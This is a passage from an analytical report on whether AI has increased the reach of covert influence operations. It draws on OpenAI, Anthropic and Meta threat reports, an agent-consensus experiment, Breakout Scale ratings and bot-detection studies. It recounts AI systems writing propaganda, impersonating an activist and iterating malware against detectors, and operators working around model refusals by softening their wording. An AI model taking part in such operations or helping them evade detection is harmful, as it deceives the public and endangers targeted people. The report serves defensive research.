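One experiment did put AI agents in groups with real people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had participants describe the same abstract shape to a series of random partners over 40 rounds. After each round, participants saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own, so the group could gradually settle on a shared description. The researchers varied the share of participants that were AI agents.

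Agreement rose, fell and then rose again as the share of agents grew. Compared with all-human groups, it was 8% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% lower when they made up a third, and 15% lower when they made up half. At three quarters, it was again slightly above the human level, but the group now described things the way the agents did. Groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares, while groups with few agents settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit. People at first resisted wording from partners they believed were AI, then gradually adopted it.

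These agents had no political aim, and people care less about naming a shape than about voting. Still, the results suggest that a few agents in a community would mostly adopt its ways, and that a swarm might have to outnumber the real members to define what everyone agrees on. That is feasible in a small neighbourhood group and very hard in a large forum. Campaign agents also have to stick to a message. When the researchers told agents to keep to their own wording in groups where they made up a third, the agents had more influence over the ideas that remained, but agreement fell by another 10%, which might satisfy an operator who wants people to quarrel.

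### What real operations have handed over

Fully automatic posting already works on real platforms. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe a system they built for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. It read prompts from a spreadsheet, used GPT-4o to write the posts, generated pictures and videos, and published everything through fake accounts, with no human help after the initial set-up. It also recorded the results in the spreadsheet, but the researchers describe no step in which those results changed the next post, so the system was automated but not adaptive, much like the fake news program in Bangladesh.

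In an analysis included in the same study, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found that older bots interacted mostly with one another, while newer ones comment under posts by journalists and influencers in a way that fits the conversation. Cyabra attributes the change to AI-enabled automation. However, an outside observer can't easily tell an agent that chooses where to comment from an employee who pastes in a chatbot's replies. Records from AI companies are more useful for telling them apart because they contain the instructions given to the AI.

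| Operation | What AI did | What people decided | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence service, 2025 | Chose when each persona liked, shared, commented or stayed silent | Clients, political aims and strategy | Second, with some features of the third |
| Network linked to the Iranian opposition, 2026 | Held conversations as a real activist and produced content from lasting memory | Whom to impersonate, doctrine, rules and approval | Second, with some features of the third |
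| Malaysian platform, 2026 | Wrote the control software, rewrote news and drafted dossiers | Targets, clients and the number of fake views | First for content; the accounts were close to a conventional bot network |

#### The influence service of 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. When an account came across someone else's post, Claude decided whether the account's persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on the client's political aims. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language. According to the news site Candid.Technology, the service also kept records of each persona's traits and past interactions, and instructed accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm when somebody called them bots.

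Claude decided one post at a time whether and how a persona should respond. This goes well beyond a script that likes every post with a certain hashtag, because a persona could ignore posts that didn't suit it, which makes an account more believable. But Anthropic does not describe Claude comparing results across accounts, abandoning a failing narrative or moving personas to a new audience. The operators had chosen to build long-term engagement with moderate political messages instead of trying to go viral.

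The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. We can't tell from this number how many people responded, because a fake persona can interact with someone just by liking their post.

#### The agent that impersonated an activist

The network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) gave its agent more freedom in conversation. An operator had it impersonate an activist by telling it in Persian that it was now that person. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic also found that the network had collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used it to sort people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The network built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals from nearly 52,000 archived messages.

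These conversations were adaptive in that the agent responded to what each contact said. The profiles may not have made it much more persuasive, since personal information added little in most of the conversation experiments. For people living under the Iranian government, the profiles may be more dangerous than the arguments because they record who opposes it.

People still did most of the adapting across the network, mainly by updating the agent's memory files and approving its content. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory so that colleagues could reuse it. The memory files mostly kept the agent in line with decisions people had already made, rather than helping it revise its own goals.

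Another operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report used memory in the same way. A single operator, whom the company linked to United Arab Emirates officials, gave Claude a master file that repeated its mission against the Muslim Brotherhood across hundreds of sessions. A network of about 300 fake accounts then amplified the material.

#### The Malaysian control system

The Malaysian platform consisted of about 1,000 fake accounts on X, run by software that Claude had helped to write, though its sellers called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The software inflated engagement figures, and one request was for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

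AI also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse by rewriting real reports, and drafted dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. But nothing Anthropic describes suggests that the accounts reasoned about what they saw or changed course on their own. A person chose the target and the number of views, and the software delivered them, which a conventional bot network can also do. In this case AI mainly saved the company programming work, and may have let a small firm build a product that once needed a team of engineers.

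Claude refused some of the operator's requests, including work on a document it had identified as political defamation. The refusals slowed the work, but the operator kept control of the aim, negotiated milder wording and continued building towards the same result.

### Adaptation needs a clear signal

Agents can adapt without supervision when success is easy to measure. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to continue until no product detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflow.

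Likes and replies are poor evidence that an influence operation is persuading people, whereas a test for malware gives a quick and fairly definite answer. Most fake accounts also have too few readers for a reliable comparison of similar messages, so agents that tried to learn from a handful of likes would often copy posts that had succeeded by chance.

Account removals are a clearer signal, because an account either still works or doesn't. Agents are therefore more likely to learn to avoid removal than to learn to persuade users. In the formula, they would probably raise s, the share of accounts that survive, before p, the chance of changing someone's mind. None of the three operations in the table is known to have used agents that responded to removals on their own.

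### How close any operation has come

No publicly known operation has shown the self-directed adaptation predicted in the swarm argument. In all three cases, people chose the aims and overall strategy. AI made small decisions about individual posts and conversations, and in the Malaysian case it was mostly used for engineering. Schroeder and colleagues themselves warn against mistaking coordination for autonomy, or varied wording for reasoning about goals.

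The agent campaigns in Iran, China and Israel that the New York Times reported in September 2026 came closest to coordinating and adapting on their own. But neither that reporting nor Meta's account of systems that adapt content shows that agents noticed a tactic was failing and replaced it with a better one without being told to.

To prove that, investigators would need the agents' logs showing the feedback they received and the change they then made, with no human instruction in between. They would also have to compare the agents' results with those of similar accounts that kept to the original plan. AI companies have such logs for their own customers, and Anthropic's reports show how much investigators can learn from them. But the September campaigns ran on open-weight models, so no AI company has a record of what their agents decided.

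## How far operations that used AI have spread

Most of the operations that AI companies have caught reached very few people. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of OpenAI's cases rise above Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's content has travelled. In October 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed one operation it rated Category Four and another it rated Category Five. All of these operators used ordinary commercial chatbots, so comparing the operations that spread with those that didn't gives some idea of how much the chatbots mattered.

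### Two Chinese campaigns with almost no audience

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China. The operators of one, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", seem to have worked on the social media team of a private technology company that served provincial governments. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In one case they asked it to make comic strips from a regional newspaper's reporting on what a grid operator pays to reserve power capacity. They posted the comments and images on X next to links to real news stories.

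The operators used ChatGPT to help write work reports, one of which recommended building an audience on Facebook through lifelike personas, advertisements and repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. But OpenAI found no meaningful sign that people outside the operation picked up its posts.

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. The operators wanted cartoons of President Trump but none of China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the campaign in Category One.

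A group of X accounts falsely complained that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data. OpenAI thinks they belonged to the same network as Tech and Tariffs. None of them appears to have posted text from OpenAI's models, yet they did no better than Tech and Tariffs, and no widely followed real account repeated their claim. The operators may have used another company's model, so this isn't a clean comparison of writing with and without AI. But the accounts OpenAI checked most closely had few or no followers, and almost nobody reads even a well-written comment from such an account.

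### A think tank built from copied articles

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a front website that claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and Western countries look weak.

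OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site credited to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes under the wrong name. The site attributed one paper on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Other texts were probably machine translations. A report on Germany called the "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

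ChatGPT had a small part in this. The operators used it for posts advertising the articles, replies asking real Substack users to follow the institute, and posts criticising Ukraine and the German government on a German-language Telegram channel. They also used it to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. As far as OpenAI could tell, none of the articles on the website came from its models.

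The operation's social media posts typically got few views. Its Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though OpenAI does not say how many of those were real people. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

At LKM's costs, a model could have written new articles for about two cents each. OpenAI thinks the operators copied real research to make the site look legitimate, which generated articles could not have done as well. An invented article may read like scholarship, but it lacks the sources and data an expert would check.

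### Dark Clark

The operation that OpenAI rated Category Five depended even less on AI-written propaganda. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Russian operatives hired local researchers under Clark's name, paid their salaries and told them what to work on. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know who they were working for. Lautman reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

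The high rating seems to come from a different part of the operation. The operatives posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. NPR reports that OpenAI considered this its widest-reaching case because a political figure had responded in public.

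This old-fashioned deception needed a believable email, a school that obeyed it, journalists who found the event newsworthy and a politician who could use the story. According to NPR, the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work. Lautman adds that they used it to translate and edit material, so ChatGPT may have improved the Spanish in the emails, but a Russian organisation with paid staff in Latin America could surely have found someone to write them.

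AI contributed more to some of the operation's fakes. Antoniuk reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government would soon declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. In another clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. A TikTok video claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight Russia, but the Ecuadorian fact-checkers Lupa Media reported that this was false.

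A denial shows that officials were worried about a rumour, but not how many people believed it, and it spreads the rumour further. The clip about the water supply probably worked because it came during a political crisis, when people had reason to fear that it was true. A model can write the script for such a clip in seconds, but a person could write it in a few minutes, and the operatives still had to choose when to release it.

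The operatives' reports are unreliable. OpenAI found that in some reports, operatives exaggerated successes or took credit for events that would have happened anyway. They also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations linked that story to Politology, the successor to the Wagner Group's influence arm. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology also ran Dark Clark. It did confirm that the articles about the school events appeared in the press, so the Category Five rating rests on more than what the operatives told their superiors.

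Writing these reports with ChatGPT also exposed the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives were using AI to do less work, as many people do, and that this helped get them caught. AI saved Dark Clark some office work but may have hurt the operation overall.

### Fake journalists and real editors

AI writing mattered more in the Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed on the same day and rated Category Four. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and prepare pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen online outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the operators might be a commercial firm working for a client,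 but could not identify them.

Linvill argues that AI did more than save effort here, because it produced language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. An editor is likely to reject an article with three mistakes in its opening paragraph. This case is the best evidence so far that better writing can raise r, the number of real people each message reaches.

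The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists, according to NBC News, as cited by NPR. It is a better example of fake journalists getting past editors than the American site Daily Kos, where one of them posted in the community section. Anyone can sign up to post there, and staff do not review posts before publication.

The volume was also small. A hundred articles in about 15 months is six or seven a month, which one fluent freelance writer could manage, so the operators gained little from AI's speed. The model mainly saved them from hiring a skilled English writer, who would have cost money and might have exposed the operation.

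Other operations have paid news outlets to publish their articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that used ChatGPT to write long Spanish-language articles criticising the United States and got them published in mainstream Latin American outlets. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), some appeared as sponsored content. Leaked documents from Politology include a list of articles that it paid outlets to run. Operators who are willing to pay may not need especially good prose to get published.

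Publication did not guarantee readers either. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is only a rough upper limit on how many people might have seen a post there about an article. Nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles.

### A radio station that already had listeners

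The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four through Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group founded. A Russian-speaking operator gave Claude a topic and pro-Russian and anti-French arguments, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts for daily use. He told it to avoid the formatting habits that make AI text recognisable. According to Anthropic, the operators also got material onto the national broadcaster. They offered places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists run by a Russian state media group, in exchange for airtime.

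The operator also used Claude for much of the station's office work, including writing employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scoring employees' articles, and recommending whom to dismiss. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

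INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that Politology's coordinator in the country had basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost little more than €20 a month each. INPACT/AEOW, which investigates Wagner and its successors, obtained the invoices. The coordinator appears to be the operator Anthropic later described. OpenAI told INPACT/AEOW that the ChatGPT accounts had mostly been used to translate and summarise press reviews.

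The coordinator had lived in France for years and run a translation business in Paris until 2025. If he was the man behind the Claude account, he could have written the scripts in French himself, and AI mainly gave him time for other work. The station appears in Politology's budget documents and was broadcasting for years before Claude existed. AI may have made its programmes cheaper or more frequent, but Anthropic's report contains no audience figures and no evidence that more people listened because of AI.

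The same reasoning applies to four people who used Claude to produce content for Russian state media. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets ran versions of the same story, so it looked as if they had confirmed it independently. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, he also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Another operator had Claude write captions, news tickers and voice-over scripts, at least one of which went on air.

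Anthropic found that the widest authentic reach among its influence cases came through state media, including FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television. These outlets already had audiences before their staff used Claude. The state media items that Anthropic matched to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a broadcast for which it gives no audience figure.

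### The ratings side by side

OpenAI's early cases spread little. In May 2024 it disclosed five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None scored higher than Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). One Russian network, which OpenAI called "Bad Grammar", generated political comments for Telegram, as The Decoder reported. It also used AI to debug the program that posted them. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that some posts from the Chinese network Spamouflage received replies only from other fake accounts in the same network.

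The table covers these cases and later ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly those with a published rating.

| Operation | Disclosed by | What AI did | Distribution channel | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | OpenAI, May 2024 | Wrote posts, comments and articles; debugged code | Mostly their own accounts and websites | Two or lower |
| Stop News, from Russia | OpenAI, October 2024 | Helped to make news videos (as of 2025) | Its own X, YouTube and TikTok accounts | Three, later in doubt |
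| Data Center Bandwagon, probably a Chinese company | OpenAI, June 2026 | Wrote comments, code and work reports; made images | Fake accounts, including on X | No breakout found |
| Tech and Tariffs, probably from China | OpenAI, June 2026 | Wrote comments; drew cartoons | Fake accounts on X | One |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia | OpenAI, August 2026 | Wrote promotional posts; designed logos | Its own website and accounts, Telegram channels | Three, lower end |
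| Iranian fake journalists, possibly a hired firm | OpenAI, October 2026 | Polished articles; wrote pitches and comments | About a dozen online outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark, from Russia | OpenAI, October 2026 | Wrote internal reports, some forged documents and audio scripts | Latin American and Polish media, a fake research centre | Five |
| One operator in Kenya | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
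| LKM Company, France | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote and rewrote articles | About 70 fake news sites and their X accounts | Two |
| Istanbul company targeting Malaysia | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote software, news and dossiers | About 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site | Two |
| Network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Anthropic, September 2026 | Impersonated an activist; produced content | The movement's own media and accounts | Two |
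| One man in Bangladesh | Anthropic, September 2026 | Invented news stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote manuals, personas and messages | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| One operator linked to UAE officials | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote reports, UN testimony and files on targets | About 300 fake accounts, a front organisation | Three |
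| Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | A Wagner-founded radio station, local outlets | Four |
| Four people working for Russian state media | Anthropic, September 2026 | Wrote articles, captions and scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | No rating |

OpenAI and Anthropic rated 18 of these operations, counting the five from May 2024 separately. Only three reached Category Four or higher.

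### How far the ratings can be trusted

The companies apply the scale differently, and the difference matters most at Category Three. OpenAI put the International Burke Institute in that category because it was active on several platforms and showed "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Anthropic gave the fake news operation in Bangladesh the same rating because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

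Anthropic did not apply that rule consistently in its report. It noted that the Malaysian operation had also used several platforms, but rated the operation Two, having seen no breakout into real communities. By that standard, the Bangladeshi operation would also be a Two.

The scale may also understate the importance of the operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which Anthropic rated Three because it ran across several social media platforms. The operator wrote testimony for two supposedly independent witnesses to the war in Sudan to give at the UN Human Rights Council. He also created an organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. In its overview, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as part of a live Council session, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. If the speeches did take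 place, the diplomats who heard them may have mattered more than everyone who saw the 300 fake accounts, and a scale that counts communities and platforms would barely reflect that.

The case for Category Three is stronger for the Iranian state institutions. They ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged reports from the security services, and they paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards also spread the material. These channels presumably had their own followers, but those followers probably already supported the government.

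Anthropic was just as inconsistent in rating operations that used their sponsors' own media. The MEK-linked network used the movement's television and radio stations, and Anthropic rated it Two because the content stayed within the network's own outlets. The operation in the Central African Republic also relied on a station its sponsor had founded, but Anthropic rated it Four. Local news outlets and the national broadcaster carried some of its material, which may justify a higher rating, but hardly a difference of two categories. Anthropic did not rate the content for Russian state media, which aired on global television.

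An operation can also raise its OpenAI rating by exaggerating its success, if investigators take its claims at face value. OpenAI originally put Stop News, a Russian operation that makes news videos for audiences including Africans, in Category Three, largely because of its claimed "information partnerships" with other organisations, which were probably fictional. In a 2025 update, OpenAI reported that the operation's main Africa account on X had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four reposts.

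OpenAI has an advantage in applying the scale because Ben Nimmo, who designed it, led the company's investigations. OpenAI also requires Category Three operations to have reached some real audience. This stricter rule is more useful, because an operator could otherwise reach that category by uploading a video to three websites. Under it, two of the three cases that Anthropic rated Category Three would be Category Two. The difference between Two and Three in the table is therefore too unreliable to support any conclusion about AI. The gap between the three highest-rated operations and the rest is more reliable, because investigators could check the broadcasts and published articles themselves.

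### Did AI or the channel make the difference?

All three of the highest-rated operations got their content into media that already had an audience. This pattern is partly built into the scale, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the channel matters more than AI. Category Four requires that mainstream media carried the content. An article placed in a news outlet can therefore qualify even if nobody reads it, but a network of fake accounts needs a journalist to pick up its posts, however many people see them.

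Comparisons within a single operation are more informative, because the staff and the AI model stay the same while the channel changes. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write articles and batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Outlets around the world published the articles, but OpenAI found relatively few likes, views or replies for the comments. According to NPR, OpenAI also investigated the impact of the campaigns that the Russian and Iranian operators mentioned in their internal reports. It found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to have reached wider audiences than those that relied on fake accounts.

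In February 2026, OpenAI described "Operation Trolling Stone", in which fake accounts posted AI-written content in several languages about the arrest of a Russian in Argentina. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI stressed that engagement depended largely on the accounts' reach and size, not on whether the content came from AI.

The operations that relied most on AI for their content did not spread very far. LKM had Claude write thousands of articles and stayed at Category Two, and the Kenyan operator's batches of posts stayed at Category One. Dark Clark used AI mainly for office work and reached Category Five, but it also had paid researchers, contacts in several countries and time to plan deceptions. Operations with those resources have less need to mass-produce posts, so the table partly compares well-funded operations with cheap ones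 and doesn't show that AI-written content spreads badly.

Luck also plays a large part. Stop News had about 1,900 followers on TikTok, where its most viewed video got 63,300 views and its least viewed got 87, though both were made with the same general method. Stop News was a Category Three operation, but its most viewed video may have reached more people than some of the Iranian articles, which were in Category Four. No similar view counts are available for those articles. The views did not improve Stop News's rating because OpenAI saw no sign that other people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

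In May 2024, Nimmo told NPR in an interview carried by LAist that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution. "You can generate the content," he said, but without a credible way to get it in front of people, "you're going to struggle". Two and a half years later, that is still true of nearly every case in the table. The Iranian journalists are the main exception, since AI seems to have helped them get distribution by making their articles acceptable to editors. This worked only with small and medium-sized outlets, and the operators still had to find the right editors and invent people those editors would trust.

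These results favour the sceptics over those who expect swarms on one point, which is that text posted in bulk by fake accounts rarely spreads beyond those accounts. They are much weaker evidence about what autonomous agents could do, because none of the three highest-rated operations is known to have used one. The MEK-linked network did use an agent, but its rating did not count its private conversations with Iranians. If agents eventually spend months earning followers in real communities, they will be building their own audience, which none of these operators used AI to do at scale.

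### Operations without AI

Operations have also reached high ratings without AI. Secondary Infektion reached Category Five with the leaked trade documents in 2019, and the Internet Research Agency's street protests in Houston reached Category Six in 2016. OpenAI said that Dark Clark and the Iranian operation closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. It compared the fake research centre to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency.

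A false story can also spread without an organised operation behind it. OpenAI examined a hoax built around a tweet that seemed to come from a clumsy Russian troll. Other people's tweets about it spread at least a thousand times as far as the tweet itself, moved to other platforms and led to inquiries from mainstream media. OpenAI placed the hoax near the top of Category Three, above nearly all the operations it had disclosed by the end of 2024. People shared it without being paid because it fit their existing belief that Russian trolls were inept.

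These examples do not show that operations without AI spread further on average. People remember Secondary Infektion and the Houston protests because they were unusual. A fair comparison would need ratings for many similar operations, some with AI and some without, from the same investigators and the same years.

It may be too late to collect a comparison group of operations that did not use AI. Meta identified generative AI in every network it disclosed in its August 2026 report, though sometimes only in profile photos. Researchers could instead compare operations by how much they rely on AI, but they would have to account for budget, staff and access to the press. They would also need to know how many people actually read the content, which the Breakout Scale does not measure. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and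 quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

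## What takedown records show and what they miss

Unlike AI companies, social media platforms rarely learn how an operator wrote a post, but they know which accounts published it, who followed those accounts and how long they lasted. In the formula for an operation's effect, platforms are therefore best placed to measure s, the share of accounts that survive, and r, the number of real people each message reaches. However, they mostly publish the number of accounts they have removed.

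### What the platforms publish

Meta gives the most detail. For each network it lists the accounts, Pages and groups it removed, roughly how many accounts followed them, what the operators spent on advertisements, and which countries they worked from and targeted. Google and TikTok usually publish shorter entries, with the number of YouTube channels or TikTok accounts in each network and a line or two about its origin and message. Twitter, now X, used to release the posts themselves, but stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

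Sources also differ in whether they count accounts or networks. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) cites, without endorsing the figure, an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform. Meta has counted 14 Chinese networks since it began reporting. Both figures could be right, because a network may have ten accounts or many thousands.

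Meta's statements about AI have become less reassuring over time. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that covert networks had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" with generative AI. He added that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. This figure leaves out most of what an influence operation would use a language model for, because fact-checkers don't rate opinions posted by fake accounts.

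By late 2025, many of the networks Meta removed were at least testing AI. Meta (2025) wrote that operators could do without cartoonists, designers, writers and translators, but that it had not yet seen AI bring a "step change" in their ability to evade detection. The savings had not made operations more successful either, which Meta attributed to catching them early.

Every network Meta disclosed in August 2026 used generative AI in some form, and Meta wrote that the situation had shifted "in ways that warrant close attention". It had previously called the gains from AI in influence operations incremental and said that greater efficiency had not brought greater success. In August it repeated neither claim, but it again said it could find the networks by their behaviour. It had not yet seen anyone use agents extensively at scale, and it called the defenders' advantage "real, but likely not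 indefinite". A month later, the New York Times reported on agent-run accounts, some of them on Meta's platforms.

Meta's remaining claim, that it can still detect these networks, concerns only account survival (s). An operation could lose as many accounts as before and still benefit from AI if the surviving accounts post more or persuade better.

### Why counts of removed accounts cannot give uplift

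The number of accounts a platform removes is the number of fake accounts multiplied by the share it catches. A platform that removes 1,000 accounts may have caught nine in ten of about 1,100, or one in ten of 10,000. If it removes 2,000 the next year, operators may have created twice as many accounts, or investigators may have become twice as good at finding them.

Meta's takedown totals show no obvious surge. Its count of networks from Russia, Iran and China rose from 81 in December 2024 to 108 in August 2026, an increase of 27 in about 20 months. In 2024 alone, Meta removed around 20 new operations from all countries. But these totals could stay level while the number of operations grew, because some operators had, according to Clegg, moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards.

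The number of networks also depends on how investigators separate one from another. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that buys crude advertisements, have added a series of smaller campaigns with different tactics. Investigators could count ten of these as ten networks or as one persistent operation.

Reporting schedules have changed as well. Meta (2026) lists quarterly threat reports up to May 2025, then none until December, and has since moved to half-yearly ones. The report labelled as the second half of 2026 appeared in August and mostly covers the first half. The numbers can also change when staff work differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in measured bullying and harassment on Facebook largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Those figures concern ordinary rule-breaking,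 but the number of covert networks a company finds presumably depends even more on how many investigators it employs and what they look for.

A network's size is also a poor guide to its audience. The table shows five of the networks Meta disclosed in August 2026.

| Network | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Advertising | Use of AI that Meta describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | 184,200 on Pages, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 | Nothing specific |
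| Israel, probably a firm with several clients | 1,263 | 32,500 on Pages, 248,000 on Instagram | $100 | Automated comments suited to each post |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram | None reported | Some of the content |
| Russia, behind the International Burke Institute | 24 | 200 on Pages, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 | Photos, videos and biographies of invented experts |
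| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | 500 on Instagram | None reported | Articles for fake news sites |

The Israeli network had 33 times as many accounts and Pages as the one in France and Spain, but only about one and a half times as many followers. Many of its accounts existed to comment on its main accounts, a system its operators called "Mother-Child". The Burke Institute network had some of the most elaborate AI personas Meta has described, but hardly any followers.

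Follower counts can overstate an operation's reach because some followers are fake and real followers may never see a post. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network whose Instagram accounts had about 41,000 followers, yet real communities barely engaged with it.

Comparing the rows cannot establish that AI personas don't attract followers, because none of these networks can serve as a no-AI baseline. Meta also does not state in its entries which posts a model wrote or when the operators began to use one, which rules out a before-and-after comparison like the one for DC Weekly.

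Early removal also hides what an operation might have achieved. If Meta catches a network in its first weeks, the network's small audience reflects Meta's speed as much as the operators' ability. This matters most for agents meant to win trust over months, because we can infer almost nothing from an account's first three weeks about what it would have done in a year.

### Are AI-run accounts harder to find?

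AI could still make operations more effective by helping accounts avoid removal. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes the first well-documented case on Twitter. The researchers searched for posts containing "as an ai language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals, and found 12,226 posts from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers followed those links to a network of 1,140 bots, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites.

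The fox8 bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so the network was closer to a spam operation than a political one. The bots used stolen selfies and followed and replied to one another. Each followed about 13 others in the network, and this number varied much less than it did among ordinary users. Any two fox8 bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had posted the same ChatGPT phrase.

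The researchers knew where to look only because the operators had published ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. The bots' coordination then revealed the network, but software for recognising AI-written text could not reliably tell the bots from people. A more careful operator would have removed the refusals, and nobody knows how many such networks were active at the time.

Later studies also find that information about an account is more useful than its text for detecting bots. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained two versions of a bot detector on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or bot. One version used only details such as the account's age, its followers and how complete its profile was, while the other used only the profile's text and one post.

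| Information used | Bots missed | Flagged accounts that were human |
|---|---|---|
| Account history and profile | 11% | 7% |
| Text | 36% | 22% |
| Both | 10% | 6% |

Adding text to the account details barely improved detection. If that held for current operations, better writing would do little to protect a fake account. However, the accounts dated from before ChatGPT, and the human ones were unusually easy to recognise. Nearly half were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical human account had almost 10,000 followers. The software may be much worse at telling bots from ordinary people with few followers.

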